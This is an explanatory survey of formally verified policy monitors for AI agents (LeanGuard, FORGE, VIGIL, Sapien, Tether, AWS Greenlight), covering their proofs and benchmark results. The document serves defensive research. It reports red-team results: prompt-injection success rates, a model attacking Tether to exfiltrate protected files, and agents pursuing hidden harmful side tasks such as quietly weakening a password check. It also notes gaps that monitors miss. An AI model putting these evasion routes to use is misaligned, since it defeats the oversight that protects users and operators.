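SINCE(*w*, *p*, *q*) ⇔ ∃*j*: *q*(*e*ⱼ) ∧ *t*ₙ − *t*ⱼ ≤ *w* ∧ ∀*k* > *j*: *p*(*e*ₖ)

The hospital could use this to require a bedside check after every pump change. Let *q* mean "a nurse checked the patient" and *p* mean "this event is not a pump change". When a nurse has checked the patient and there has been no pump change since, the formula is true and the engine can permit another change. That change makes the formula false until the next check.

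LeanGuard's operators refer to the past, but LeanLTL's refer to the future, so Sankar and colleagues listed the history from newest to oldest. Moving forward along the list then means moving back in time, so ONCE becomes LeanLTL's "finally" and SINCE becomes its "until".

### What the theorem covers

The main theorem states that, for every formula *φ*, every meaning *I* of its basic conditions, and every history *h*:

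evaluate(*φ*, *I*, *h*) = true ⇔ trace(*h*) satisfies the LeanLTL meaning of *φ* under *I*

The theorem covers histories of any length, unlike a bounded search. Lean checks the proofs when the policy is built, so they add no work when the agent makes a call.

Sankar and colleagues extended the result to the whole decision. LeanGuard permits a call only if at least one permit applies, every applicable requirement holds, no forbid applies, and no relevant part of the evaluation causes an error. The last condition removes the danger in Cedar's treatment of forbid rules, because LeanGuard denies the call if the past dose is missing or the addition overflows. However, an event missing from the history causes no error. LeanGuard refuses a change it should permit if a bedside check is missing, and it may permit an overdose if the record of a dose is missing.

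The theorem also holds for any meaning the author gives to the basic conditions. The operators do not include a sum, so the hospital would write the dose total as an ordinary Lean function. If that function left out some doses, the theorem would still be true. The hospital could prove separately that the function is correct, because Lean can both run the function and reason about the same code. But someone would have to write that proof, whereas SymCert checks a Cedar policy automatically.

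The theorem does not cover several other parts of the system, and a mistake in any of them can lead to a wrong decision without contradicting the proof. An adapter turns the customer database into facts for the policy, and other software turns a conversation into a record of the customer's consent. For the customer-service tests, a language model drafted the formal rules from written ones, and people corrected them by hand. The trusted computing base also includes the Lean compiler. The Cedar team avoided this dependence by deploying Rust code.

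LeanGuard also handles simultaneous calls. Before a permitted call runs, the monitor records a reservation that uses up any single-use approval. If the tool does not report whether the call succeeded, the reservation stays in place, so the agent cannot repeat an action that may already have happened.

### LeanGuard's experimental results

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work. They wrote 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean. In 1,390 runs without a guard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbid. Seventeen of these broke a temporal rule, for example because the agent had not yet identified the customer. With LeanGuard, the agents carried out no forbidden calls, as expected from a monitor that releases only calls the rules permit. The results on overhead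 and remaining harm are therefore more useful.

| Setting on τ²-bench | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No guard | 72.7% |
| LeanGuard, with no explanation of denials | 68.9% |
| LeanGuard, with an explanation of each denial | 70.9% |

The drop from 72.7% to 70.9% was not statistically significant, but this does not show that enforcement has no effect on task completion. In the retail tasks, completion fell from 73.9% to 66.0%. In a larger test of one model, with four runs per task, retail completion fell from 86.9% to 75.0%.

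A language model judged the runs against the original written policy. It found violations in 9.7% of runs without a guard and 6.5% of runs with LeanGuard and explanations. Some of these were the judge's mistakes. Others involved requirements that nobody had formalized, such as a rule against transferring customers to a human agent too early. A few came from faulty consent records. In the tests, another language model stood in for the customer's confirmation screen, and one approval it produced did not preserve the customer's payment limit.

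Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. LeanGuard cut the success rate of attacks in the agent's direct instructions from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of attacks hidden in material the agent reads from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agents had no permission to change data, so they completed only 12.5% of harmless tasks, down from 53.1%. A rule against all changes would have stopped many of the same attacks. These percentages exclude 10% of the runs without a guard and 14% of those with one, mostly because conversations grew too long or the benchmark's judge failed.

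LeanGuard permitted no call that changed data in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false diagnosis or advice that ignored an allergy. Even with complete mediation of tool calls, a hospital agent that cannot exceed the dose limit could still persuade a nurse to do so by hand.

LeanGuard can also search for a permitted version of a denied call. If a patient has received 80 mg and the agent asks for 40 mg, the search could propose 20 mg and prove that the policy permits it. A clinician would still have to decide whether half the intended dose is a sensible treatment. In tests on recorded denials, the search repaired 88 of the 252 calls that failed because of their arguments, in a median time of two milliseconds. The running monitor does not yet use this search.

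### FORGE, VIGIL and Sapien

Other monitors can express rules that are awkward in Dogwood or LeanGuard, but with less proof behind their decisions.

FORGE tracks influence as well as order. Suppose two agents are working at once, and a doctor's approval reaches only the first. In a single log, the approval comes before the second agent's action, so a rule that requires only an earlier approval would allow the action. FORGE's graph has no path from the approval to that action, so a rule that requires such a path denies it. FORGE's rules are recursive, so they can follow influence through any number of messages and agents. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on τ²-bench with three much stronger models than those in the LeanGuard tests. Average task completion rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in the retail tasks, so enforcement does not always make an agent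 less useful.

VIGIL can require two events to involve the same value. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that estimates a camera's motion from a car's video, then uses the estimate to find moving objects. A rule requires the agent to validate the estimate before using it, but the agent validates only the final output, which passes. VIGIL finds no earlier validation of the same estimate and blocks the step that uses it. It checks the rule by giving Z3 the recorded events and the rule as one formula. Because all the events are known, the solver always reaches an answer, but that answer covers only one run, while SymCert's answers cover every possible request.

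Li and colleagues also include rules that require an event to be followed by a response. VIGIL checks these rules when the run ends, which is too late to prevent the harm. Schneider's limit applies no matter how powerful the solver is.

Sapien denies any sequence of actions that its policy doesn't permit. Its policies are regular expressions over tool calls, with conditions on earlier results. If a user asks the agent to refund last week's payment, the policy can require the agent to read the list of transactions first, and then allow a payment only if the recipient and amount match a sender and amount on that list.

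| System | What its rules can describe | Basis for trusting its decisions | Role of language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogwood | Order, time windows, counts and sums within a session | Cedar's proofs and tests, for the step after it has read the history | Can draft rules from a description |
| LeanGuard | Order and time windows, plus any condition written in Lean | Lean proof for every formula and history | Drafted the τ²-bench rules; simulated consent in those tests |
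| FORGE | Chains of influence of any length, across agents | Argument from the design, and an existing Datalog engine | Can translate rules; rules can call classifiers |
| VIGIL | Order, absence and shared values in one run | Written translation rules and the Z3 solver | Drafts policies from written specifications |
| Sapien | Permitted sequences, with conditions on earlier results | Enforcement by a fixed program, and an informal assumption that the policy matches the user's intent | Writes a policy for each task; can judge some conditions during the run |

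The results of VIGIL and Sapien depend heavily on the language model's work. On 152 labeled runs, VIGIL detected 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Z3 decides each formula exactly, so most of the errors probably arose when VIGIL turned written specifications into rules or raw tool calls into events.

Tiffany and colleagues examined whether Sapien's policies would block an attack even if the attacker fully controlled the agent. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, but only 62–85% on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. To protect the policy from attackers, Sapien initially shows the model that writes it only the user's request and the tools' documentation. But if the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list, Sapien fills in part of the policy after the agent has read the list, so anyone who can edit the list may have some influence over the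 policy.

Sapien can also use a language model to check things that are hard to express in logic, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document, but there is no proof that the model's answer is correct. A task-specific policy suits a personal assistant whose proper actions change with every request. The hospital's dose limit is the same for every task, so its staff can write the rule once, review it and prove properties of it before any agent uses the pump.

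## Tether: enforcing policy on programs whose effects must be inferred

An engine can check the hospital's dose rule because a call to the pump tool names the drug and the amount. Many agents instead work through a shell, the program that runs typed commands on a computer, and the text of a shell command may reveal little about what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to delete old build files and recompile a project. A file in the project determines what `clean` deletes. In one of the paper's two example projects, `clean` deletes only a build folder, and in the other it deletes the source code and its recorded history. An engine that sees only the command has to make the same decision in both cases.

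The fifth claim behind a guarantee, that the facts the engine reads are true, is the difficult one here. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) presents a system from Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities that does a trial run of each command, infers its effects, and uses a policy engine written in Lean to decide whether to keep the result.

### Trial execution in a disposable copy

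Tether handles each command in five steps:

1. It starts the command in a temporary layer on top of the computer's files. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer.
2. A tracing tool records the command's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. A local proxy holds every outgoing network request.
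3. A component called Isolate translates this record into abstract actions. Tether has 11 of these, including read, copy, delete, upload and gaining administrator rights.
4. The Lean engine checks each abstract action against the policy.
5. If the engine permits them all, Tether applies the changes to the real files. If it denies any, Tether discards the layer.

The file isolation method comes from `try`, a tool that Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues built for software whose inner workings the user cannot see (*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, 2026).

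Unlike file changes, network requests can't be undone once sent, so the proxy holds each request until the engine has checked everything the command has done so far, then forwards or drops it. A command can therefore send a permitted request and still lose its file changes because of something it does later.

### Labels and the three commands

Suppose an agent may read a company's server inventory for local checks and may upload status reports to an outside website, but must not send the inventory there. The agent uploads a report file, copies the inventory over it, and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but the engine should permit only the first because the second would send the inventory.

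Tether distinguishes them by giving every file a label for how confidential its contents are. The labels form a lattice, a structure that Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, introduced for this purpose. A lattice is a set of labels with an order ⊑, in which any two labels *a* and *b* have a least upper bound *a* ⊔ *b*, called their join, and a greatest lower bound. The join is the lowest label that is at least as high as both:

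*a* ⊑ *a* ⊔ *b* and *b* ⊑ *a* ⊔ *b*

*a* ⊑ *c* ∧ *b* ⊑ *c* → *a* ⊔ *b* ⊑ *c*

Denning derived these properties from what it means for information to flow. If a program is allowed to copy *a* to *b* and then *b* to *c*, a rule against copying *a* to *c* directly would be inconsistent, so the order has to be transitive. A value computed from two inputs may reveal something about either, so its label has to be at least as high as both of theirs.

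Tether's benchmark policy uses two scales. Confidentiality runs from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and integrity runs from Trusted to Untrusted. Each label pairs a confidentiality level with an integrity level, and the join works on each part separately. If a program combines the inventory, labeled (Sensitive, Trusted), with an outside file, labeled (Public, Untrusted), the result is (Sensitive, Untrusted).

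Let σ(*f*) be the label of file *f*. In simplified form, copying *f* to *g* sets σ(*g*) to σ(*f*), and the policy permits an upload of *f* only if σ(*f*) ⊑ Public. The three commands then give:

| Command | Inferred action | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | upload(report, website) | Public | Permit | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | copy(inventory, report) | Public | Permit | Sensitive |
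| Upload the report | upload(report, website) | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

If the agent first copies the inventory through ten temporary files, each copy passes the label on and the same rule still denies the upload. Dogwood handles this case less well because it keeps a log of events but no label for each file. One of its rules can match a single copy followed by an upload, but a chain of two copies needs another rule. Sistla and colleagues calculate that covering chains of up to *k* copies takes *m* + *m*² + ... + *m*ᵏ patterns, where *m* is the number of kinds of copying action. With three kinds and up to four copies, that is 120 patterns, none of which matches a chain of five. A broader Dogwood rule could forbid uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block a report copied from a public template.

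Tether also keeps a label *T* for the agent's context, which is everything the language model has read so far. Reading a file *f* changes *T* to *T* ⊔ σ(*f*), and anything the agent then writes from its context gets a label at least as high as *T*. Copying a file doesn't change *T*, because the model never reads the contents. This is less restrictive than raising *T* whenever a command touches a file, but *T* never goes down. If the agent displays the inventory to check it, the full policy denies every later upload to the outside website, even of public files. Tether has no action for lowering a label after a review, although Sistla and colleagues say one would be easy to add.

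### Inferring effects by over-approximation

System calls show which files a program read and wrote, but not what it did with the data in between. Isolate therefore over-approximates, treating every flow of information that the record allows as if it had happened. If a script reads `a.txt` and later writes `b.txt`, Isolate reports a copy from `a.txt` to `b.txt`, even if the written text had nothing to do with `a.txt`. If a program reads five files and then sends something over the network, Isolate reports five uploads.

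These assumptions err towards denial. A script that reads the inventory, checks that it has the right number of rows and writes "ok" to a status file will make that file Sensitive. The agent can no longer upload it to the outside website, although "ok" reveals almost nothing. In the terms used for policy analysers, such a method is designed to be sound, even if that makes it incomplete.

Some information flows would not appear even in a perfect record of what happened. Denning's example is the statement "if *a* = 0 then set *b* to 0", where *b* is not 0 at the start. If *b* is unchanged afterwards, an observer learns that *a* was not 0, although the program copied nothing. She called this an implicit flow. Detecting such a flow requires analysing what the program could have done, which a record of one run does not contain. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that Tether cannot guarantee control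 of implicit flows, because it enforces only safety properties of single runs.

Other agent systems avoid inference by having each tool declare its flows. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* presents Fides, which tracks confidentiality and integrity labels as an agent plans its tool calls. In such a design, according to Microsoft, each tool passes labels from its arguments to its results. Declaring flows works well for a tool that sends email, because its developer knows its effects in advance. It is harder for a shell, because the declaration would have to cover every program the agent might run or write.

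### Four theorems about the engine

The evidence for Tether's engine is separate from the evidence for its policy and for Isolate. Sistla and colleagues proved four theorems in Lean that hold for every policy in Tether's language and every lattice of labels:

- If a rule in a policy denies an action, adding more rules to that policy cannot make the engine permit it.
- A policy can require another policy. If the required policy denies an action, the combined policy also denies it.
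- The order in which an author writes the rules makes no difference to any decision.
- A denied action leaves all the labels and the agent's privileges as they were.

These resemble the theorems about Cedar's authorizer and are about as easy to prove. The last one follows almost directly from the engine's definition, which returns the old state after a denial. With these guarantees, an author can combine policies written by different people without studying how the rules interact. For example, a company could require a security team's policy in every project, and no project's own rules could weaken it.

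Tether's prototype runs the same Lean code that the theorems describe, so it has no gap like the one between Cedar's model and its Rust code. Sistla and colleagues suggest a Rust version with differential random testing for heavier use, which would reintroduce that gap.

### Seven invariants of the benchmark policy

The policy for the experiments has 24 rules in four parts, along with long lists of paths and hosts. It permits any action that no rule forbids, whereas Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so a forgotten rule is more dangerous here. To check the policy, Sistla and colleagues stated seven invariants and proved each of them for permitted traces of any length:

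| Invariant | What holds whenever the policy permits every action |
|---|---|
| No secret access | If the agent starts without Secret data, no Secret data enters its context |
| No tainted escalation | After the agent has seen Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, it cannot gain administrator rights |
| System integrity | The agent cannot change protected system files, apart from listed exemptions |
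| No tainted protected edits | After the agent has seen such data, it cannot change even the exempted files, apart from caches |
| No exfiltration | Secret data stays on local hosts, and Sensitive data reaches only those and listed services |
| Host blocklist | The agent sends nothing to a blocked host |
| Host allowlist | The agent uses only local hosts, listed services and hosts declared for the task |

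The proofs work by induction. Let *T*ₙ be the confidentiality label of the agent's context after *n* actions. For confidentiality, the first invariant is that if *T*₀ ⊑ Sensitive, then *T*ₙ ⊑ Sensitive for every *n*.

The claim holds at the start by assumption. Suppose it holds after *n* actions. Only reading a local resource or receiving data from the network changes the context's label. Each replaces *T*ₙ with *T*ₙ ⊔ σ(*r*), where *r* is the source, and the policy permits it only if σ(*r*) ⊑ Sensitive. *T*ₙ and σ(*r*) are then both at or below Sensitive, so by the second lattice property their join is too. The claim therefore holds after *n* + 1 actions.

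That argument is about labels, and a label could in principle become out of date. The theorem therefore also covers the flow of the data itself, defined without reference to labels. It guarantees that contents labeled Secret at the start never reach the agent's context, however many files they pass through.

Unlike SymCert's results, these proofs cover whole histories, but each invariant needed a proof of its own.

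The last two invariants guarantee less than their names suggest. In the published policy, the list of blocked hosts is empty and the list of declared hosts matches every host, so both invariants are true but restrict nothing until somebody fills in the lists. Anyone who reads the seven invariants instead of the 24 rules still has to read the lists they refer to.

### Why a language model may write the proofs

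Sistla and colleagues built their system because language models are unreliable, but they could still use one to write the proofs because Lean's kernel checks every step and rejects faulty proofs. The model may instead propose a trace that breaks the invariant, which Lean can check by running it. If the model finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, it remains unknown whether the invariant holds. As with any Lean theorem, policy owners need to read the seven statements and the definitions behind them, but not the proofs.

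Anyone who accepts proofs from a model needs more than a success message from Lean. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same class as deliberately deceptive ones, because a Lean file can contain code that runs while Lean processes it. In the strictest procedure it describes, a person writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file, and a tool called comparator builds the proposed proof inside a sandbox. Comparator then replays the proof through the kernel outside the sandbox and confirms that it proves exactly that statement.

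The kernel can contain mistakes. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two that could have let malicious code prove any statement, even a false one. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and it did not affect people who used comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that the second did affect them. The independent checker nanoda did not have the second bug, but it had a different one, since fixed, and Ramana Kumar demonstrated that a single proof could exploit both. An honest proof attempt would be very unlikely to trigger such a bug. For a critical policy, the owner can recheck the proofs with little effort, using an up-to-date kernel and several independent checkers, as Lean's developers did with Cedar's proofs.

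### Testing the inference layer

No theorem covers Isolate. If it misses an action, the engine may keep a label too low and permit something the policy should deny, even though all the proofs still hold. Isolate is therefore part of Tether's trusted computing base, along with the tracing tool, the file layer, the network proxy, Lean's compiler and the Linux kernel, which has no proof like seL4's.

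Sistla and colleagues tested Isolate by fuzzing, a form of random testing. Their fuzzer makes a plan, such as copying the inventory to a temporary file, adding that file to a report and uploading the report. The plan determines the correct sequence of abstract actions. The fuzzer then turns the plan into a working script, choosing at random among the many ways to carry out each step on Linux. Isolate infers a second sequence from running the script. The Lean engine evaluates both sequences from the same starting labels, and if the decisions or the final labels differ, Isolate's inference was wrong.

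Unlike the IAM team's comparison of two engines, this test has a right answer that the plan fixes in advance. But the fuzzer can only try the mechanisms built into it.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, also attacked the complete system. It tried to send a protected file to an outside address in five tasks and to alter protected files in five others, with up to 15 rounds per task. The fuzzing and these attacks exposed gaps in Isolate, not in the proved engine. After repairs, the attacker's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of the system.

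A repaired gap stays closed because the repair changes a fixed program, while a gap addressed by improving a prompt may reopen. The zero count is still weak evidence that no gaps remain, because it comes from ten tasks and one attacking model, and a second copy of that model discarded every attempt that used something Tether does not claim to cover.

### Results on recorded runs

The main evaluation replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest has system-administration tasks in 88 Linux environments, and LinuxArena has software tasks in 10 larger ones. In benign runs the agent does only its assigned job, while in attack runs it also pursues a harmful side task.

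Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a language model decides whether each command may run. They used Claude Sonnet 5 as that model and tested it with its default rules, then with Tether's policy and task settings added to its instructions.

| Monitor | Attack runs blocked | Benign runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
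| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Tether's advantage over Auto Mode is clearest in the attacks it stopped. With the policy in its instructions, Auto Mode raised fewer false alarms than Tether overall, but more on one of the two benchmarks. It wrongly blocked 1.7% of benign runs on LinuxArena, compared with Tether's 5.0%, and 14.7% on MonitoringBenchHonest, compared with Tether's 2.3%. Auto Mode also gave different verdicts on the same run at different times, and neither version detected attacks hidden inside scripts.

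Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that much of the advantage comes from observing a command's effects, regardless of what then makes the decision. Their system, Caper, also runs each command in a sandbox first, but a language model judges a short report of what happened. They built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a tool that destroys a file, and paired each with a harmless version that has the same request and command but a different tool. A monitor that reads only the text cannot distinguish the two versions. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of the six existing systems they tested. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions. On a second benchmark, SABER, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper. Caper still depends on a language model's judgment, and its benchmarks differ from Tether's, so the percentages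 cannot be used to rank the two systems.

### The price of the false alarms

In 50 of the 74 benign runs that Tether wrongly blocked, the agent edited a protected file the task had not mentioned, for example while installing a package. In seven others, it contacted an undeclared outside host. Sistla and colleagues argue that Tether was right to flag these 57 runs and could ask the user for approval instead of blocking them. Asking is reasonable for an undeclared host, but installing a package is routine, and people who have to approve it repeatedly will stop reading the requests. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests.

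The other 17 runs show the drawback of over-approximation most directly. A command that searches every file on the computer for a word also opens the secret ones, so Isolate treats the agent as having read them, and the engine blocks what follows. Sistla and colleagues call this a fundamental limit of monitoring through system calls.

Even a low false-alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 runs would include 100 attacks, and Tether would block them all if its record held. At a false-alarm rate of 4.7%, it would also block about 4,650 harmless runs, so roughly 98% of its blocks would be false alarms.

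### Runs outside the 100% figure

The perfect score applies only to runs that Tether can model. Sistla and colleagues left out runs they could not replay from start to finish, including those that needed outside services they could not imitate. They kept only the remaining runs in which every action happened in the foreground, the tracing tool could record it, and Isolate defined its meaning. A high score on this subset is close to what the design is meant to guarantee. It is good evidence that Isolate and the policy work together as intended on realistic commands, but it does not estimate how many attacks Tether would stop in use.

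The 344 attacks also overlap, because the 199 from MonitoringBenchHonest share only four harmful side tasks. A perfect score is therefore weaker evidence than it would be on 344 independent attacks, where it would put the miss rate below about 0.9% with 95% confidence.

Tether applied the same rules to every task, but Sistla and colleagues set the labels separately for each one. They used the task description, and no information about the attacks, to decide which files were sensitive and which paths and hosts the agent could use. Somebody would have to do the same work in a real deployment, and the proofs don't protect against mistakes in it. For example, if nobody labels the inventory, it defaults to Public and the engine permits the upload. The researchers also used a language model to refine the shared rules, running drafts on benchmark traces, so the policy may block more harmless work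 on tasks that weren't used to design it.

Sistla and colleagues excluded some runs from their main test even though they could replay them. Of these, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena were beyond any formal monitor, because detecting the harm requires judging the meaning of what the agent wrote. For example, an agent asked to repair a login page might quietly weaken the password check, and its system calls would look just like those of an honest repair. The paper does not give the number of replayable runs it excluded, so the percentages cannot be converted into shares of all attacks.

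Tether could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5% with a stricter policy that forbids all background processes and database connections. This policy would not distinguish harmful connections from harmless ones, so it would also block many ordinary server tasks that need these processes and connections. The 4.7% false-alarm rate does not include those blocked tasks.

Sistla and colleagues propose adding a trusted language model that reads the content and reports its own abstract actions to the engine. The guarantee would then depend on that model's judgment. For the infusion pump, a hospital can avoid most of this uncertainty by giving the agent no shell on any machine that can reach the pump, and instead giving it only a tool that takes the patient, drug, rate and amount as arguments.

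## AWS Greenlight: turning written rules into logic

A pump tool that takes the patient, drug, rate and amount as arguments gives the engine clear facts to check. Somebody still has to turn the hospital's written instructions into rules about those facts, and the rules have to express what the hospital means. That requirement is intent, the third claim behind a guarantee. AWS Greenlight, a new AWS service, uses a language model to do much of the translation. AWS presented it as a preview at its re:Invent 2026 conference and, according to ENTER.CO's *AWS Greenlight*, has published no prices.

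### From company documents to enforced rules

Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes how Greenlight drafts and checks policies for AI agents. By default, Greenlight denies an agent access to every tool and network destination, and a team decides which connections to allow. A language model drafts policies from material the team selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning, AWS's term for checking by mathematical logic, to flag conflicting rules and find ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. The team can see which scenarios and recorded calls a change would block before accepting it.

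Greenlight deploys the approved policies to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. Both work outside the agent, so the agent cannot edit the rules. The team can later give Greenlight logs of recent activity, which it uses to propose updates for approval.

AWS already let customers write AgentCore rules in ordinary language and have software convert them to Cedar. Greenlight also infers rules from an agent's past behaviour. Inferred rules are harder to check because there is no written sentence to compare them with. Suppose that, in the pump's logs, no patient with kidney disease ever received more than 45 mg in a day. The model could propose 45 mg as the daily limit for these patients, but nobody could tell from the logs whether doctors were following a rule or had no patient who needed more.

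### What AWS claims

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued at the conference that small error rates add up. He calculated that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake, ITWeb reports (the figure is closer to 37%). He said agents using Greenlight never break their specified rules, because the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation". AWS concludes in its announcement, quoted in TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'*, that agents "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks".

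Shawn Bice, an AWS vice president, was more careful in an interview for Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. Greenlight shows a counterexample if it finds a path that breaks a rule. If it finds none, Bice calls the result a mathematical proof, but only for the principles and system that the organization specified and modeled. He also said that Greenlight is just one tool among several and that AI safety has no miracle solution.

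Bice's version is the accurate one. Garman's "never" is defensible for *specified* rules if the engine is correct and every action passes through it. His "no chance of misinterpretation" is true of the engine, which can evaluate a formula in only one way, but not of the language model, which had to interpret a sentence to write the formula.

Garman's arithmetic also applies to translating the rules. LoanLogics, which sells mortgage-auditing technology and plans to use Greenlight, has to follow thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks. If a model had a 99.9% chance of translating each policy correctly, and its mistakes were independent, the chance that it translated 1,000 policies without a mistake would again be 37%. A mistranslated rule would also cause the same error on every matching request, while an agent's random error might occur only once.

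### Why no theorem reaches the sentence

A theorem can connect two things only if both have exact definitions. The IAM team could prove that its Dafny program followed its specification because both were formal texts. An English sentence has no exact definition, so to prove that a formula means the same thing, somebody would first have to write down exactly what the sentence means. That text would itself be a translation, and it could be wrong in the same way as the formula.

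*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states the condition that an ideal translation would meet, which it calls mutual entailment. Let *N* be the written source, *P* the formal policy and *S* the set of states that the deployment can reach. Then for every action *a*:

∀*s* ∈ *S*: *N* allows *a* in *s* ⇔ *P* allows *a* in *s*

An engine can compute the right-hand side, but the left-hand side is a reader's judgment, and two careful readers may disagree. If software made that judgment instead, its answers would be probabilistic, so it could provide evidence that the condition holds but could not prove it.

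An organization could write its rules in a restricted form of English with a fixed grammar, so that each sentence had exactly one translation into logic. It would then be possible to prove properties of the translator. The organization would still need to know that each translation matched what the rule's writer meant.

### One instruction and two rules

Suppose a pharmacist at the invented hospital adds an instruction to the four existing pump rules: "halve the dose for patients with kidney disease". The existing rules limit the rate to 10 mg per hour and the 24-hour total to 100 mg. One translator takes "dose" to mean the rate, and another takes it to mean the total:

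- Rule A: forbid the change if the patient has kidney disease and the rate is above 5 mg per hour.
- Rule B: forbid the change if the patient has kidney disease and *G* + *q* is above 50 mg.

As before, *G* is the amount given in the past 24 hours and *q* is the new amount. Ana Ruiz, an invented patient, has kidney disease and no allergies, and has received 30 mg. An agent acting for her assigned nurse considers two programs:

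| Proposed program | Under rule A | Under rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mg per hour, stopping after 40 mg | Permit, since 4 is not above 5 | Deny, since 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 8 mg per hour, stopping after 10 mg | Deny, since 8 is above 5 | Permit, since 30 + 10 = 40 |

Neither rule is stricter than the other, so the hospital cannot choose one as the safe option. Whichever reading was right, enforcing both rules would deny Ana a treatment that the pharmacist meant to allow.

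A third translator might decide that the pump must deliver exactly half of what the doctor ordered, rather than at most half. If the doctor had already halved the order because of Ana's kidneys, this rule would give her a quarter of the usual amount. "Kidney disease" is also ambiguous, because it could mean a diagnosis in the record or a laboratory result below some threshold. A patient whose kidneys have just failed may have the result days before the diagnosis.

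Three readings of "dose" and two of "kidney disease" give six possible rules. All six can pass Cedar's validator, and SymCert could prove properties of any of them. A check for conflicting rules would find no conflict, because the translator puts only one of the six into the policy.

### A study of translated medical rules

Mondl and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to translate 88 medical-record rules into Cedar. Another research group had drafted the rules with GPT-5.2 and written guardrails by hand for 23 of them. The recorded runs covered 300 ordinary tasks and 50 adversarial ones in each of three settings (one adversarial run was missing).

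With the handwritten guardrails active, the runs broke none of those 23 rules, yet the Cedar policies blocked 167 of the 300 ordinary runs, including 85 of the 86 in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues explain that their policies cover more of the 88 rules. Wider coverage must account for some of the blocks, but a mistranslated rule that stops legitimate work would also raise the count. They did not count how many blocks were correct, so the study provides no figure for translation accuracy. Some of the Cedar rules are also extra constraints that Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed from the other group's software.

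The comments in the published policies are more informative about errors. They record several places where a Cedar rule and the written rule differ, or once did:

| Written rule | Cedar version | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mark an order as urgent only if the user asked for that | An earlier version blocked urgent orders even when the user had asked | Contradicted the text, and was later replaced |
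| Retrieve only what is needed | Blocks queries for more than 50 results | Adds a number that the text does not contain |
| If an entry looks like a duplicate, confirm that a new one is intended | Blocks every duplicate | Drops the exception |
| No backdating without authorization | Compares dates but not times of day | Covers only part of the rule |
| Do not fill in missing details by assumption | None | Leaves out the rule |

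Dropping the exception for duplicates prevents the agent from recording some valid repeat measurements, because the software treats two observations as duplicates if they record the same kind of measurement with the same value. If a nurse took a patient's blood pressure twice and got the same reading, the agent could not record the second one in the same session.

Leaving out a rule is more dangerous in Mondl and colleagues' system than in Greenlight, because their policy set, like Tether's, permits whatever no rule forbids. Greenlight denies by default, so a forgotten permission stops somebody's work, and that person is likely to complain. This default does not help if the translator includes the permission but omits one of its conditions.

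### What "up to 99%" measures

The launch reports on Greenlight give no figures for how accurately it translates written rules into logic. AWS has published figures for an older product, Automated Reasoning checks, which tests what a chatbot writes instead of what an agent does. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) demonstrates the product on a mortgage policy. The customer uploads a document of up to about 100 pages, and the service extracts variables, such as the credit score and down payment, and the rules that relate them. When a chatbot answers a question, the service translates the question and answer into logic and checks them against the rules.

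The result is "valid" if the answer is correct under the rules, "invalid" if it is incorrect, and "satisfiable" if that depends on further assumptions. Suppose approval requires both a minimum down payment and a minimum credit score. The statement that a customer with a large enough down payment qualifies is satisfiable until the customer's score is provided.

The announcement does not describe the test or sample behind its "up to 99%" figure. A later post, AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, narrows the claim to "unambiguous translations from natural language to formal logic". This excludes sentences like the pharmacist's, where the whole difficulty is choosing the right translation.

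In *A neurosymbolic approach to natural language formalization and verification*, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) explain that the service deals with ambiguity by translating each statement several times and checking whether the translations are logically equivalent. On their benchmarks, they report soundness above 99% and a false positive rate near zero in identifying valid statements. Both figures concern the same mistake, calling a statement valid when it is not. As with any sound analysis, a service can avoid this mistake by declining to answer.

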